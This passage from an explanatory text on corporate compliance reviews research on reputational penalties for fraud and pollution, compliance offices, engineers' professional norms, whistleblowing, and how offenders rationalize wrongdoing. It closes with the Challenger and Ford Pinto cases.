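The method, which economists call an event study, starts from an estimate of what the shares would have done without the news. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used a standard version. They took each company's daily returns over 260 days, ending two days before the announcement, and fitted the line

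expected return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the shares usually move with the market, and α is their usual drift. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Armour and colleagues added up the abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after. They subtracted the fine and any compensation from the resulting loss and counted the rest as reputational loss. Pollution studies also subtract clean-up costs.

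Suppose an imaginary chemical company is worth $2 billion and has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. News breaks that it has leaked solvent into a town's groundwater. Over three days the market falls by 1 percent and the company's shares fall by 6.2 percent. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 percentage points of that, so the abnormal fall is 5 percent, or $100 million. If the company pays a fine of $15 million, damages of $20 million and clean-up costs of $25 million, the remaining $40 million is the estimated reputational penalty.

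That estimate also includes anything else investors took into account. Suppose the company had been saving $500,000 a year by neglecting its tanks and will now have to maintain them. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that expense has a present value of $10 million, so a quarter of the supposed reputational penalty is the cost of obeying the law from now on. Investors may also expect the government to tighten the rules on solvents. A fall in competitors' shares on the same days would point to this, since they have done nothing to lose their customers' trust.

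An estimate from a single company is also very noisy. If the shares typically differ from their expected return by 1.5 percent a day for unrelated reasons, they differ by about 2.6 percent over three days. For this company that is $52 million, more than the estimate itself. Averaging over 40 similar companies would cut the noise to about 0.4 percent, which is why these studies report averages and can show little about any one firm.

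### False accounts

The largest reputational penalties come from accounting fraud. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 cases that American federal authorities brought over misstated accounts between 1978 and 2002. Regulators were lenient with fines, imposing them on only 47 of the companies, with a median of $890,000. Investors' lawsuits produced 231 settlements, with a median of $800,000.

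The losses in share value were much larger than the fines. Among the 384 companies with enough data, the abnormal falls on the days when news came out added up to an average of 38 percent of the company's value.

Part of that fall merely corrected a price that had been too high. Karpoff and colleagues give the example of a firm with $100 of assets that investors value at 1.5 times its assets, or $150. If managers overstate the assets by $10, the firm's value rises to $165, and it will drop by $15 when the truth comes out, even if nobody punishes the firm. To estimate this correction, Karpoff and colleagues multiplied each company's largest write-off during the enforcement period by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry.

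Correcting the companies' inflated values accounted for about 25 percent of the total loss, and legal penalties for about 9 percent. Karpoff and colleagues attribute the other two-thirds to damaged reputation, about seven and a half times the share due to legal penalties. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation.

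If a company keeps the inflated dollar when nobody catches it, the penalty model predicts from these figures that a company facing only legal penalties profits from lying unless the chance of exposure is above about 74 percent. Adding the reputational penalty lowers that threshold to about 25 percent. No one knows the real chance, but Karpoff and colleagues note that there were about 40 percent as many federal cases as companies that restated their accounts, which they call a very rough guide.

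The multiple of seven and a half is less exact than it looks. Karpoff and colleagues include managers' time spent on the investigation and the cost of new controls in the reputational loss. Fraud can also hide a failing business, and about a third of the companies filed for bankruptcy, so some of the fall may reflect bad news about the business that write-offs missed. But among the 194 companies that survived, the reputational share of the loss was even larger, at 73 percent. The loss from correcting the accounts would have to be more than three times the estimate for the reputational penalty to be as small as the legal one.

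### Pollution

An earlier study of pollution, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005), had a very different result. It found that companies lost a significant amount of market value when news of a violation came out, but that the loss was about as large as the legal penalties. Companies with larger legal penalties also lost more value. Investors seem to have expected the companies to lose little from damaged reputation beyond the legal penalties.

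The data on legal penalties in this comparison are incomplete. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, reports a sample of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for only 148. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), a working paper from the same project, also found that legal penalties varied unpredictably. When investors first read about a violation, they therefore had to guess the penalty, which the researchers could look up later.

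The result has held up, however. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original cases and confirmed it. In more recent cases they found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average, although the average legal penalty had risen. (Wehrly worked on both studies, so the replication is not fully independent.)

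This makes fear of a share-price loss a weaker explanation for compliance at large, conspicuous plants. Atkinson found that the biggest violators of the Clean Air Act often profited even after paying their penalties. If share prices fall by little more than the legal penalties, shareholders probably kept those profits.

It is harder to reconcile with the pulp-mill managers who feared the public more than the regulator. One possible reason is that a share price reflects the value of a whole company, while neighbours put pressure on a single plant. If angry residents hold up a mill's permit and this costs a $10 billion parent company $20 million, the shares should fall by 0.2 percent, a drop that would be hard to detect in an event study. The same delay could end the mill manager's career. Community pressure can therefore punish harm to strangers without measurably changing share prices.

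### Who was harmed

Economists usually attribute the gap between fraud and pollution to whether the victims do business with the firm. An investor who learns that a company lied in its accounts has reason to distrust the next set, and will want a higher return before lending it money or buying its shares. A customer who learns that a bank sold unsuitable mortgage policies will be wary of its other products. But someone who buys paper from a mill that poisoned a river still gets the same paper at the same price, so they may disapprove but wouldn't protect themselves by switching suppliers.

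Armour and colleagues tested this on British cases from 2001 to 2011, most of them brought by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the country's financial regulator. The FSA normally announced nothing until it had finished its investigation and set the fine, whereas news of American investigations leaks out over years, which makes it hard to tell what investors knew and when. British investors also almost never sued afterwards. Of 341 announcements, 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. Armour and colleagues dropped those where news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or something else had happened to the company, which left 40.

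| Average, as a share of company value | Abnormal change in share price | Fine | Compensation | Change not explained by payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | −2.31% |
| Third parties harmed (14 cases) | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0 | +0.43% |
| All 40 cases | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | −1.41% |

The study is best known for finding that reputational losses are about nine times the penalty, but that figure counts only fines as the penalty. The average loss is about five times the total of fines and compensation.

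Companies that had wronged customers or investors lost 2.31 percent of their value beyond what they had to pay, while companies that had wronged third parties had no measurable loss. The gap shrank from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 once Armour and colleagues allowed for company size, the size of the payment, the industry and the 2007 financial crisis, but it was still statistically significant.

Fourteen cases are too few to show that the penalty for third-party harm is zero. The range of uncertainty around the average includes a loss of about 1.6 percent. Half of the 14 cases were failures to report transactions to the regulator, and four were weak checks against money laundering. Investors may have reacted little because the offences seemed technical, rather than because the victims were third parties. But the fines in these cases were larger relative to the companies' value, so the regulator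 does not seem to have considered the offences trivial.

Pollution can do serious harm, yet the pollution studies found that firms lost little market value beyond the legal penalty. By contrast, Karpoff and colleagues' paper on false accounts lists earlier research that found significant reputational losses after false advertising, product recalls, air disasters and fraud against the defence department, all of which hurt people who deal with the firm. The size of these losses is less settled. Armour and colleagues mention a large study of corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith that found smaller losses, perhaps because it included less serious cases.

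Many violations harm both customers and third parties. Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted the air, but the company had also deceived the people who bought them. In such cases, a large fall in the share price is poor evidence that the market punishes harm to third parties.

In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties, because the market does so little to punish them. The British regulator had fined these wrongs more heavily, but the difference in average fines was 0.06 percent of company value, much less than the reputational penalty the firms avoided.

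### Fear of exposure and what exposure costs

All these studies cover listed companies that got caught. A company that would lose half its customers if exposed has a strong reason to obey the law, and if it obeys, it never enters the sample. The studies may therefore underestimate the reputational penalty that compliant firms would face, which is the one that matters for explaining excess compliance. They could also overestimate it if the violations that reach the newspapers are unusually bad.

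Research on tax avoidance covers both executives who held back and companies that got caught. Much tax avoidance is legal, but its victims are again mostly strangers, who lose public revenue. Many companies pass up tax savings that seem available. Researchers call this the "under-sheltering puzzle", and it resembles excess compliance. Graham, Hanlon and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives for Tax Planning and Avoidance*, surveyed nearly 600 corporate tax executives about it. Sixty-nine percent rated reputation as an important reason for not adopting a tax-planning strategy, and it ranked second among all reasons.

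The companies that did attract bad publicity seem to have suffered little. Gallemore, Maydew and Thornock (2014), in *The Reputational Costs of Tax Avoidance*, followed 118 companies that came under public scrutiny for using tax shelters (arrangements made mainly to cut tax bills). They found little evidence that these companies lost sales, advertised more, or replaced their chief executives, finance chiefs or auditors more often. The companies' shares fell at first but recovered within a few weeks.

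Both findings could be accurate if the companies with the most to lose avoid shelters. Austin and Wilson found in *An Examination of Reputational Costs and Tax Avoidance* that companies with valuable consumer brands pay tax at higher rates, though their evidence on shelters was mixed. But consumers seem to give companies little reason for such caution. Hoopes, Thornock and Wilde surveyed a representative sample of American consumers and found that they rarely boycott companies over tax. Retail scanner data also gave no compelling evidence that people buy less from a company after bad news about its taxes.

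Disclosure can lower share prices even if investors don't expect customers to leave. Share prices fell when the Australian government began to publish companies' tax information. According to *Public Tax-Return Disclosure* (Hoopes, Robinson and Slemrod, 2018), the most likely reason is that investors expected politicians to respond with tougher policies. If that is right, people who don't do business with a company can still punish it through the legislature for harming them, but the new policies may also hurt companies that have behaved well.

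*Corporate Tax Shaming*, a recent review by Hanlon, Hoopes and Shackelford (2025), concludes that companies often see a risk to their reputation and change their behaviour to avoid scrutiny, but finds no strong evidence that customers, employees, investors or others respond meaningfully. Tax executives may therefore resemble the Uruguayan firms that paid more after reading about audits, whatever the odds of being audited. Both may be weighing the penalty but overestimating it. Such restraint could last until companies are exposed and learn that the penalty is smaller than they feared. The 118 companies in Gallemore and colleagues' study had been exposed, and they went on avoiding as much tax as before.

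## Inside the firm: compliance staff, engineers and employees who object

In the penalty model, a firm is a single decision-maker. In a large company, a director approves the budget, an engineer signs off on the design, and a technician decides what to do with a bucket of solvent. None of them pays the company's fine, so whether the company follows a rule depends partly on who is responsible for enforcing it internally and on what happens to employees who object when someone breaks it.

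Many firms have a compliance function, meaning the staff, procedures and audits by which a firm polices its own conduct. Compliance staff turn a law that few employees have read into a checklist or a label on a drum, so that people can obey it by habit. They can also advance their own careers by getting others to comply. The records they leave make violations riskier, because a manager who ignored a written warning about a leaking tank can't easily claim later that nobody told him.

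### What can go down the drain

Huising and Silbey (2011), in *Governing the gap*, describe six years of fieldwork at an American research university as it built a management system for environmental, health and safety rules. The university, which they call Eastern, had more than 500 laboratories and no history of spills or radioactive leaks. Even so, EPA inspectors recorded more than 3,000 violations there over five days in 1999. Both the agency and the university considered all but one minor. The inspectors' main complaint was that nobody could show who was responsible for what. People in some laboratories that had never had an accident couldn't say what they did to avoid one.

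Facing a fine and public embarrassment, Eastern agreed to a consent decree (a binding legal settlement) and promised to create a management system over the next five years. Until then, specialists in radiation, chemicals and biological hazards had looked after compliance. The new system made scientists and their departments responsible, and gave them safety coordinators to inspect laboratories and persuade researchers to fix problems. The coordinators knew laboratory work but lacked the specialists' training. The specialists had outlasted several management fads and mostly ignored them. The written guidance was also vague. One checklist included the question of whether chemicals were stored "appropriately when not in use", with no definition of appropriate storage or of how long a chemical had to go unused before it counted as "not in use".

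Even a rule about corridors caused trouble, because the city required them to be free of obstruction but let inspectors judge whether a particular freezer or bicycle was in the way. One inspector had recently made everyone leave a building until he thought its corridors were clear enough, which can destroy experiments in progress. Researchers wanted to know how many feet they had to leave free. The safety specialist wouldn't give a number, because he judged each corridor by its building and the work done there.

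The coordinators took longer to settle what researchers could pour down a sink. At weekly meetings they pooled what they had heard from specialists, scientists, other universities and one coordinator's spouse, who told them that a 10 percent bleach solution was enough to disinfect blood. In the laboratories they saw people soak blood in bleach for anywhere from one to 30 minutes, and they settled on 20 minutes. They also found scientists pouring chemical waste down small drains in their ventilated cabinets because they believed a system in the basement would purify it.

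One building had once had its own treatment facility, so the specialists had allowed its occupants to pour away more waste than other scientists could, without explaining why. Several buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips to neutralise acid, but 40 years of renovation had removed some of the tanks and disconnected others. Scientists who moved to new laboratories kept their old habits and taught them to younger colleagues. The coordinators worked this out only after one of them made friends in the department that maintained the buildings.

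They then pushed for a single rule. A sticker above laboratory sinks now lists 11 categories of substance that can go down the drain, and everything else goes into bottles for a waste contractor. The specialists objected that no one list could suit every building and that this one would create unnecessary waste to collect. The coordinators agreed the list was imperfect, but thought a simple, cautious rule would produce better compliance overall than a precise one. In the seventh year after the decree, the EPA inspected again, declared Eastern compliant and lifted the decree. The agency acknowledged that laboratories still did not always follow every rule.

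The penalty model assumes that a firm knows what compliance involves and decides whether to pay for it. Many of Eastern's scientists did not know, and at first the people hired to tell them didn't either. Much of the improvement came from learning what compliance involved, which did not require greater fear of penalties or a stronger sense of duty. This learning also fills in a step missing from the comparison of pulp mills, where managers more committed to the environment ran cleaner plants but nobody had observed how their commitment affected work on the shop floor. Eastern's leaders resembled the mills' True Believers, and Huising and Silbey show that even with the leaders' commitment and money, the coordinators were still "flying by the seat of our pants", as one put it.

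Huising and Silbey think this kind of work needs three conditions. Outside inspections must be likely. The staff must have unscheduled time, as did Eastern's coordinators, whose fixed duties were only two inspections of each laboratory a year and a few meetings. And their superiors must leave them free to ask questions anywhere and argue with people above them. The most telling evidence for the first condition is in a footnote. Before the 1999 inspection, the safety staff tried and failed to convince administrators just below the top that the inspection threatened the university. Those administrators took compliance seriously only after the EPA found 3,000 violations.

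All three conditions were present in this one case, so it can't show which of them were necessary. Huising and Silbey also don't compare Eastern with a university that had no such system, or report how many violations there were at the end. Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey (2023), in *Rank Has Its Privileges*, remark on how little evidence there is about whether laboratory inspection systems of this kind work. Eastern also had no competitor that could undercut its prices. Its senior managers never noticed the coordinators' collaboration and credited the results to a few talented individuals. A company looking for savings could easily abolish the free time that made the work possible.

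### Offices for show

The sociologist Lauren Edelman is the best-known sceptic about such offices. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she examined how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but barely specified how to comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination policies, which showed that they were paying attention to the law, whether or not hiring or promotion changed. Edelman later argued that judges came to treat these offices and policies as evidence of compliance, so that employers had helped to decide what the law required of them.

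Eastern's case gives her argument some support. The university had a clean environmental record when the EPA faulted it, chiefly for having no clear chain of responsibility, and an organisation can draw one on a chart. The sticker is better evidence of substantive compliance than the chart because it told people at the sink what to do.

American law also gives companies a financial reason to have a compliance programme whether or not it works. Courts could reduce the fine of a company with an effective programme by up to 95 percent, according to Soltes (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*. If a company faces a 10 percent chance of a $100 million fine, its expected penalty is $10 million. The full discount would reduce that to $500,000, so a programme that earned it would be worth up to $9.5 million to the company even if it prevented no violations. The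 company would also have much less reason to avoid the violation itself.

The discount is useful only if prosecutors and judges can tell whether a compliance programme works. Soltes points out that this is difficult, and that a company's own managers also struggle to tell what their compliance spending achieves.

Even a large reward to the company may not persuade the people who set its compliance budget. Armour, Gordon and Min argue in *Short-Changing Compliance* that executives make this decision, and that those paid in shares have reason to spend too little. Compliance costs money now, while any benefit comes from preventing a scandal years later, perhaps after the executive has sold the shares. If they are right, a firm may comply less than its long-run interest would suggest, the opposite of the puzzle Harrington described.

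### What comparisons of many firms find

Several researchers have tested whether organisations with formal systems perform better. Much of this work concerns ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard under which outside auditors certify environmental management systems. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, analysed about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. An international comparison, *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements*, linked every type of system to better environmental performance, and certified systems to improvements across a wider range of pollution problems.

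Facilities choose whether to adopt a system, so these results may partly reflect the kind of manager who adopts one. A careful manager may both seek a certificate and obey the law. Potoski and Prakash also treat certification as membership of a club whose reputation is worth money to its members. If a facility joins for that reason, it sets up the office for financial gain, even if the office's staff believe in the rules.

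Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through on this commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on firms' normative motives but can't replace deterrence.

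Eastern built its system under legal threat and still satisfied the EPA, but it had a good environmental record and leaders who cared about its name, and a single case can't overturn an average. The finding about threats is more worrying for regulators who impose compliance programmes in settlements, because most of the firms involved have already broken the law. Australia's competition and consumer regulator has encouraged businesses to adopt compliance programmes since 1991, and has sometimes forced them to. In *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*, Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 of the country's largest businesses about what they had put in place. Such a survey can count policies and training courses, but if Edelman is right, firms that want to appear compliant adopt exactly these measures.

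Coglianese and Nash's *Compliance Management Systems* (2021), a review of research on several industries, found that firms with certain types of compliance management system had fewer violations and managed risk better, but the effects were modest. Large organisations also needed suitable attitudes among managers, a supportive culture and good information technology.

These results suggest that compliance offices can make a difference but can't replace inspectors. An office seems to matter when an outsider will check its work, when senior managers listen to it, and when it has enough time and money to discover what people actually do. The evidence is strongest for outside inspection, which both the fieldwork and the study of Clean Air Act plants support. The evidence that senior managers' attention matters rests more on examples, such as the safety staff at Eastern, whose warnings had no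 effect. If these offices get their influence from inspection, some of the compliance they produce depends on enforcement, even at firms that have never paid a fine.

### Engineers and scientists

Some employees bring standards to the firm that they did not learn from its compliance office. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to put public safety, health and welfare first. If overruling an engineer's judgement endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

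The philosopher Michael Davis, in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), explains why a written code of ethics might achieve more than private conscience. An engineer who is alone in refusing to approve an unsafe design may lose the job to someone who will approve it. If every engineer would refuse, the manager gains nothing by replacing one, and each engineer can refuse at less personal risk. The code works as an agreement among engineers not to undercut each other on safety, and it weakens once enough of them break it. It also has limited legal force in American industry, where many engineers work without a licence and so have none to lose.

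Davis and his colleagues later interviewed engineers and managers at a number of companies about how they settled technical disagreements. He had expected a wide gulf between the two groups. Instead, they usually described arguing until they agreed, and managers said they were reluctant to overrule engineers on safety. The famous exception is the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, when managers overruled engineers who opposed it. The interviews suggest that professional norms have much of their effect in ordinary meetings, long before anyone has to refuse an order or go to the authorities, and that effect would not appear in enforcement records. But companies that agree to let a philosopher interview their staff about ethics probably treat their engineers better than most.

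Professional norms support a legal rule only where the profession agrees with it. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, report that academic laboratories often escape safety rules altogether, because professors have high status, outsiders can't understand the work, and university policy has little effect on daily practice. Professional standing lets professors ignore safety officers, just as it lets engineers defy reckless managers. *Co-opting regulation*, a 17-month study of a bioscience laboratory, found that scientists used their own judgement to fit safety rules into their expert practices, and that this explained why they followed some rules more than others.

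People can also comply with a rule without internalizing it. Silbey (2019), in *Why do laws need to be practical?*, compared a biology department and a chemistry department with similar risks and amounts of hazardous waste. Both ended up obeying the law, but the chemists saw safety as part of doing science, while the biologists saw it as surrounding their science rather than belonging to it. Silbey attributes the difference to safety administrators who adapted their approach to each department's culture. A survey of motives would probably have found a stronger professional norm among the chemists than among the biologists, and might have led researchers to predict a difference in compliance that did not exist.

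### Employees who report

An employee who can't change a decision can still expose it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined who exposed the frauds reported at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and the regulators of particular industries exposed many of them. Investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, exposed fewer than their official roles would suggest.

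Most employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost their former responsibilities. Financial rewards encouraged employees to come forward. Employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in healthcare than in other industries. The government is often the victim of healthcare fraud, and American law gives people who report fraud against the government part of what it recovers.

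The possibility that an employee will report a violation changes the firm's calculation even if nobody does. At the imaginary plant, the regulator has a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation. If 20 employees know about it and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Together with the regulator's own efforts, this raises the chance of detection to about 75 percent. If only five employees know, the chance of a report falls to about 23 percent. A firm that wants to break the law therefore has reason to involve few people, which is hard when the violation takes many people to carry out.

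At the original odds of a fine, the extra detection only raises the expected penalty from $1,500 to about $3,750, which is still too little to make compliance the cheaper choice. The extra detection matters much more if exposure also loses the plant business. The loss needed to make compliance cheaper then falls from about $1.66 million to about $660,000. An employee may report a violation out of conscience, but a manager who complies for fear of being reported is acting on calculation.

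This example overstates the chance that someone will report, because it assumes that employees decide independently. If the firm punishes the first person who complains, the other 19 will notice and may keep quiet. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested whether fear of retaliation deters complaints in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), using increases in state unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Workers filed more safety complaints with OSHA when benefits rose. This suggests that some workers had known of hazards and kept quiet because they could not afford to be fired.

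Complaints can rise without a rise in violations, so they are an imperfect measure of wrongdoing. Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin used them in a study that Coglianese discusses in *Building Better Compliance*, combining whistleblower reports to the SEC with consumer complaints and banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Since the early 2000s, American agencies had brought fewer cases against companies and individuals but obtained larger fines. Lund and Sarin's data suggest that larger fines alone had not deterred enough corporate crime. But reports to the SEC can also rise because the agency has offered rewards for them since 2011, or because employees have heard that someone else received one.

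Rewards of this kind work best for frauds that leave money to recover. An engineer who reports that a plant is slowly poisoning people downstream may take the same risk with no chance of a share, and will rely more on conscience, support from colleagues and savings.

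## Offenders' accounts: how people in firms justify breaking rules

Fear of dismissal keeps some employees quiet about violations, but others keep quiet because they don't think anyone is doing wrong. *Business as usual*, a review prompted by scandals such as Enron and WorldCom, notes that most of these frauds needed the knowing cooperation of many employees, who were often caring parents and gave to charity. These employees presumably disapproved of fraud, but such disapproval restrains only people who see what they are doing as fraud. Offenders' accounts are the main evidence of how people come to commit fraud without seeing it as fraud.

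### Accepting a rule and breaking it

The best-known theory of how this happens comes from research on juvenile delinquents. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, argued that delinquents often felt guilty when caught, admired honest people and considered some victims off limits. Many sociologists at the time thought instead that delinquents lived by an inverted morality in which crime was right. To Sykes and Matza, delinquents seemed to accept the rules but claim exceptions, much as the criminal law makes an exception for self-defence. A neutralization is a justification that lets people break a rule they accept without thinking themselves wrongdoers. Sykes and Matza argued that it comes before the act and makes it possible.

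Sykes and Matza described five techniques, and a manager at an imaginary plant who lets untreated waste into the river one night could use all of them. He can deny responsibility by saying that head office refused to pay for a new pump. He can deny injury by saying that the river is large enough to dilute the waste. He can deny the victim, either by saying that the anglers downstream deserve it for harassing the company for years, or because he has never met anyone who uses the water. He can condemn the condemners by saying that the town's own sewage works breaks its permit every spring. Or he can appeal to higher loyalties by saying that a shutdown would cost 200 people a week's pay.

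Sykes and Matza thought people feel a norm less strongly when the victim is absent, unknown or abstract. Victims of third-party harm are often all three. Share prices also seem to react little to such harm, so conscience and the reputational penalty may be weakest in the same cases.

Researchers who studied firms later added other justifications, including "everyone does it", "the rule is unreasonable" and "the company needed it". According to *Crimes of Obedience and Conformity*, wrongdoing in organizations is distinctive because offenders can implicate other people, by saying that a superior gave the order or that colleagues did the same. In competitive industries, managers can nearly always justify a breach as necessary by claiming that a less careful rival would otherwise win. "Everyone does it" may even be true. Among the Hunan vegetable farmers, believing that others complied was one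 of several motives that, in combination, were associated with compliance, so believing that others break the rule may weaken the norm as well as excuse a breach.

### What convicted offenders say

The criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed imprisoned embezzlers for *Other People's Money* (1953). He concluded that they were trusted employees who had a money problem they felt unable to share, realised they could secretly solve it with the firm's money, and told themselves they were only borrowing. He thought that calling it "borrowing" was part of the cause, because it let them take the money and still think of themselves as trustworthy.

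*Denying the guilty mind* (Benson, 1985) found that convicted white-collar offenders generally denied being criminals, though many felt guilt and anguish. Their explanations depended on the offence. Antitrust violators, who had fixed prices or shared out markets with competitors, said they had followed long-standing practice in their industry. Tax offenders said that everybody cheats a little, or that they had made a mistake. People convicted of fraud were the most inclined to claim innocence and blame others. Embezzlers could not easily present theft as ordinary business, so they more often admitted it and described it as a lapse in an otherwise honest life. Embezzlers steal from their employers, so their accounts are less relevant to excess compliance, which concerns rules that people might break on their employers' behalf.

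According to Tri States Public Radio's *White collar criminals deny guilt* (2005), Benson has said that white-collar offenders usually explain at length why no crime took place, while many street criminals admit breaking the law and explain why they had to. The contrast may be smaller than interviews suggest. *Accounting for Identity Theft* reports that surveys support it less well, although they still find differences in how the two groups see themselves.

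The antitrust cases are closest to the puzzle of compliance, because the crime benefited the firm and the offenders' peers approved of it. In the 1960s Gilbert Geis studied executives who had fixed the prices of heavy electrical equipment. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, argues that the executives knew price-fixing was illegal but did not regard it as deviant because they were conforming to the norms of their industry, although Geis's work had become a standard example of cold calculation.

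### How an excuse becomes a routine

People in firms don't have to invent a new excuse each time they break a rule. In *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, Ashforth and Anand (2003) describe three processes that reinforce one another. Institutionalization makes a corrupt act part of the organization's structures and routines. Rationalization supplies self-serving beliefs that justify the act, and socialization teaches newcomers to see it as permissible or even desirable.

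Suppose the imaginary plant's manager opens a bypass valve during a storm and sends untreated waste into the river. In the next storm the shift supervisor opens it without asking, and later someone adds the valve to the storm checklist. Staff tell each other that the treatment system wasn't designed for storms. A new technician learns the checklist from colleagues she respects and has no reason to wonder whether the permit allows the bypass. By then, the employees who follow the checklist most diligently break the law most reliably. Anand says in the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual* that the behaviour "creeps up on people". Eastern's safety coordinators used the same force of habit to spread compliance when they put stickers above the laboratory sinks.

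In some firms, wrongdoing is normal from the start. Jenkins and Delbridge studied a company whose employees had accepted lying as part of the job since it was founded, because its commercial success depended on deception. *Boiling the Frog Slowly* (Suh, 2018) reports more varied accounts from executives involved in false financial reporting. Some said they had followed social cues, gone along with requests or identified with a core group. Others said they had made a deliberate decision, or had stumbled into misreporting while trying to fix a chaotic accounting system. Executives have reason to prefer the less deliberate accounts, which make them look less culpable.

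### The limits that moved at NASA

Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger avoids some of this difficulty, because she worked largely from records made before there was a disaster to explain. Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Vaughan used an archive of more than 200,000 documents to reconstruct decisions about the boosters since 1977. She concluded that managers had followed NASA's rules throughout, contrary to the usual explanation that they had knowingly broken safety rules under pressure to keep to the schedule.

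The boosters came back damaged from some flights. Each time, engineers treated the damage as a new risk, investigated it, found what looked like a local cause and fixed it. They calculated that the joint could tolerate such damage and classified it as an acceptable risk. The next few flights often had no damage, which seemed to confirm their judgement. When more damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted, so each anomaly they accepted widened the limit for the next. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

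Money and schedules discouraged them from stopping to find out why the joint behaved as it did. NASA had promised Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself by flying often. Reviewers outside the group questioned its analyses aggressively before every flight, but the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on the group for their information about the joint.

On the eve of the launch, forecasters expected an overnight low of 18°F. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. They discussed this with NASA in a conference call, without video, that linked 34 people at three sites. The engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and NASA managers found errors in them. Allan McDonald of Thiokol told the Presidential Commission investigating the accident that NASA had considered the temperature data inconclusive because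 one of the worst leaks had occurred on one of the warmest launches.

Thiokol's staff then left the line to confer. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that one senior manager was told to "take off your engineering hat", and that senior managers then reversed the engineers' recommendation. When Thiokol's staff came back on the line and recommended a launch, nobody at the other sites knew that the engineers still objected.

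The evidence the engineers needed already existed. According to findings in the Los Angeles Times (1986), O-rings had shown heat damage on every launch below 61°F but on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above. The discussion concentrated on flights with damage, some of them launched in warm weather. The link between cold and damage became clear only when investigators included the flights without damage, which Vaughan reports they first did after the accident.

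Davis expected shared professional norms to protect engineers from this kind of pressure, but here one of those norms led Thiokol's engineers to lose the argument. Like NASA's engineers, they expected quantitative proof, and they had only a weak analysis and a strong suspicion. Roger Boisjoly, who had inspected the damage from the previous coldest launch, wrote in *Telecon Meeting* that his "whole being was driven to action". Even so, Vaughan concludes that all but one of the Thiokol engineers left the call expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe.

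The Presidential Commission judged NASA more harshly than Vaughan did and found that the agency had played down the worsening joint problems in briefings. Vaughan admits that her account also benefits from hindsight. Every new machine has anomalies, and engineers who accept them usually avoid an accident. Because her study starts from an explosion, it can't show how often gradually accepting anomalies leads to one.

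### Inside Ford's recall office

Dennis Gioia tells a similar story about decisions he took part in at Ford. He joined the company in 1972 as a critic of big business who hoped to reform it from within, and by the following summer he was coordinating its recalls. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia 2013, first published in 1992), he explains why he twice voted against recalling the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when the car was hit from behind.

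He had about 100 active recall campaigns to oversee, and he looked for faults that were frequent or had a traceable cause. Reports of Pinto fires were few and did not point to a faulty part. Seeing a burnt-out Pinto disturbed him enough that he raised the matter with his colleagues, but all of them, including him, voted against a recall. Staff later learned that fuel tanks had ruptured in eight of Ford's 11 crash tests. They compared the Pinto with other small cars, found it "merely the worst of a bad lot", and voted against a recall again. The comparison was a respectable form of "everyone does it", because staff considered whether the car was much worse than its rivals instead of whether it was safe enough.

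Gioia attributes his votes to a "script", a mental template that guides what people notice in a familiar situation and how they respond. His script for recalls did not include ethical considerations. This differs from neutralization, because a person has to notice a moral problem before arguing it away, and Gioia remembers no strong sense that there was one.

His explanation comes from his own field of research, and it reflects better on him than cowardice or ambition would. He acknowledges that it may be "personal revisionist history". However, he owned a Pinto the whole time and later sold it to his sister. This evidence doesn't depend on his memory of his motives, and it is hard to reconcile with his believing that the car was dangerous.

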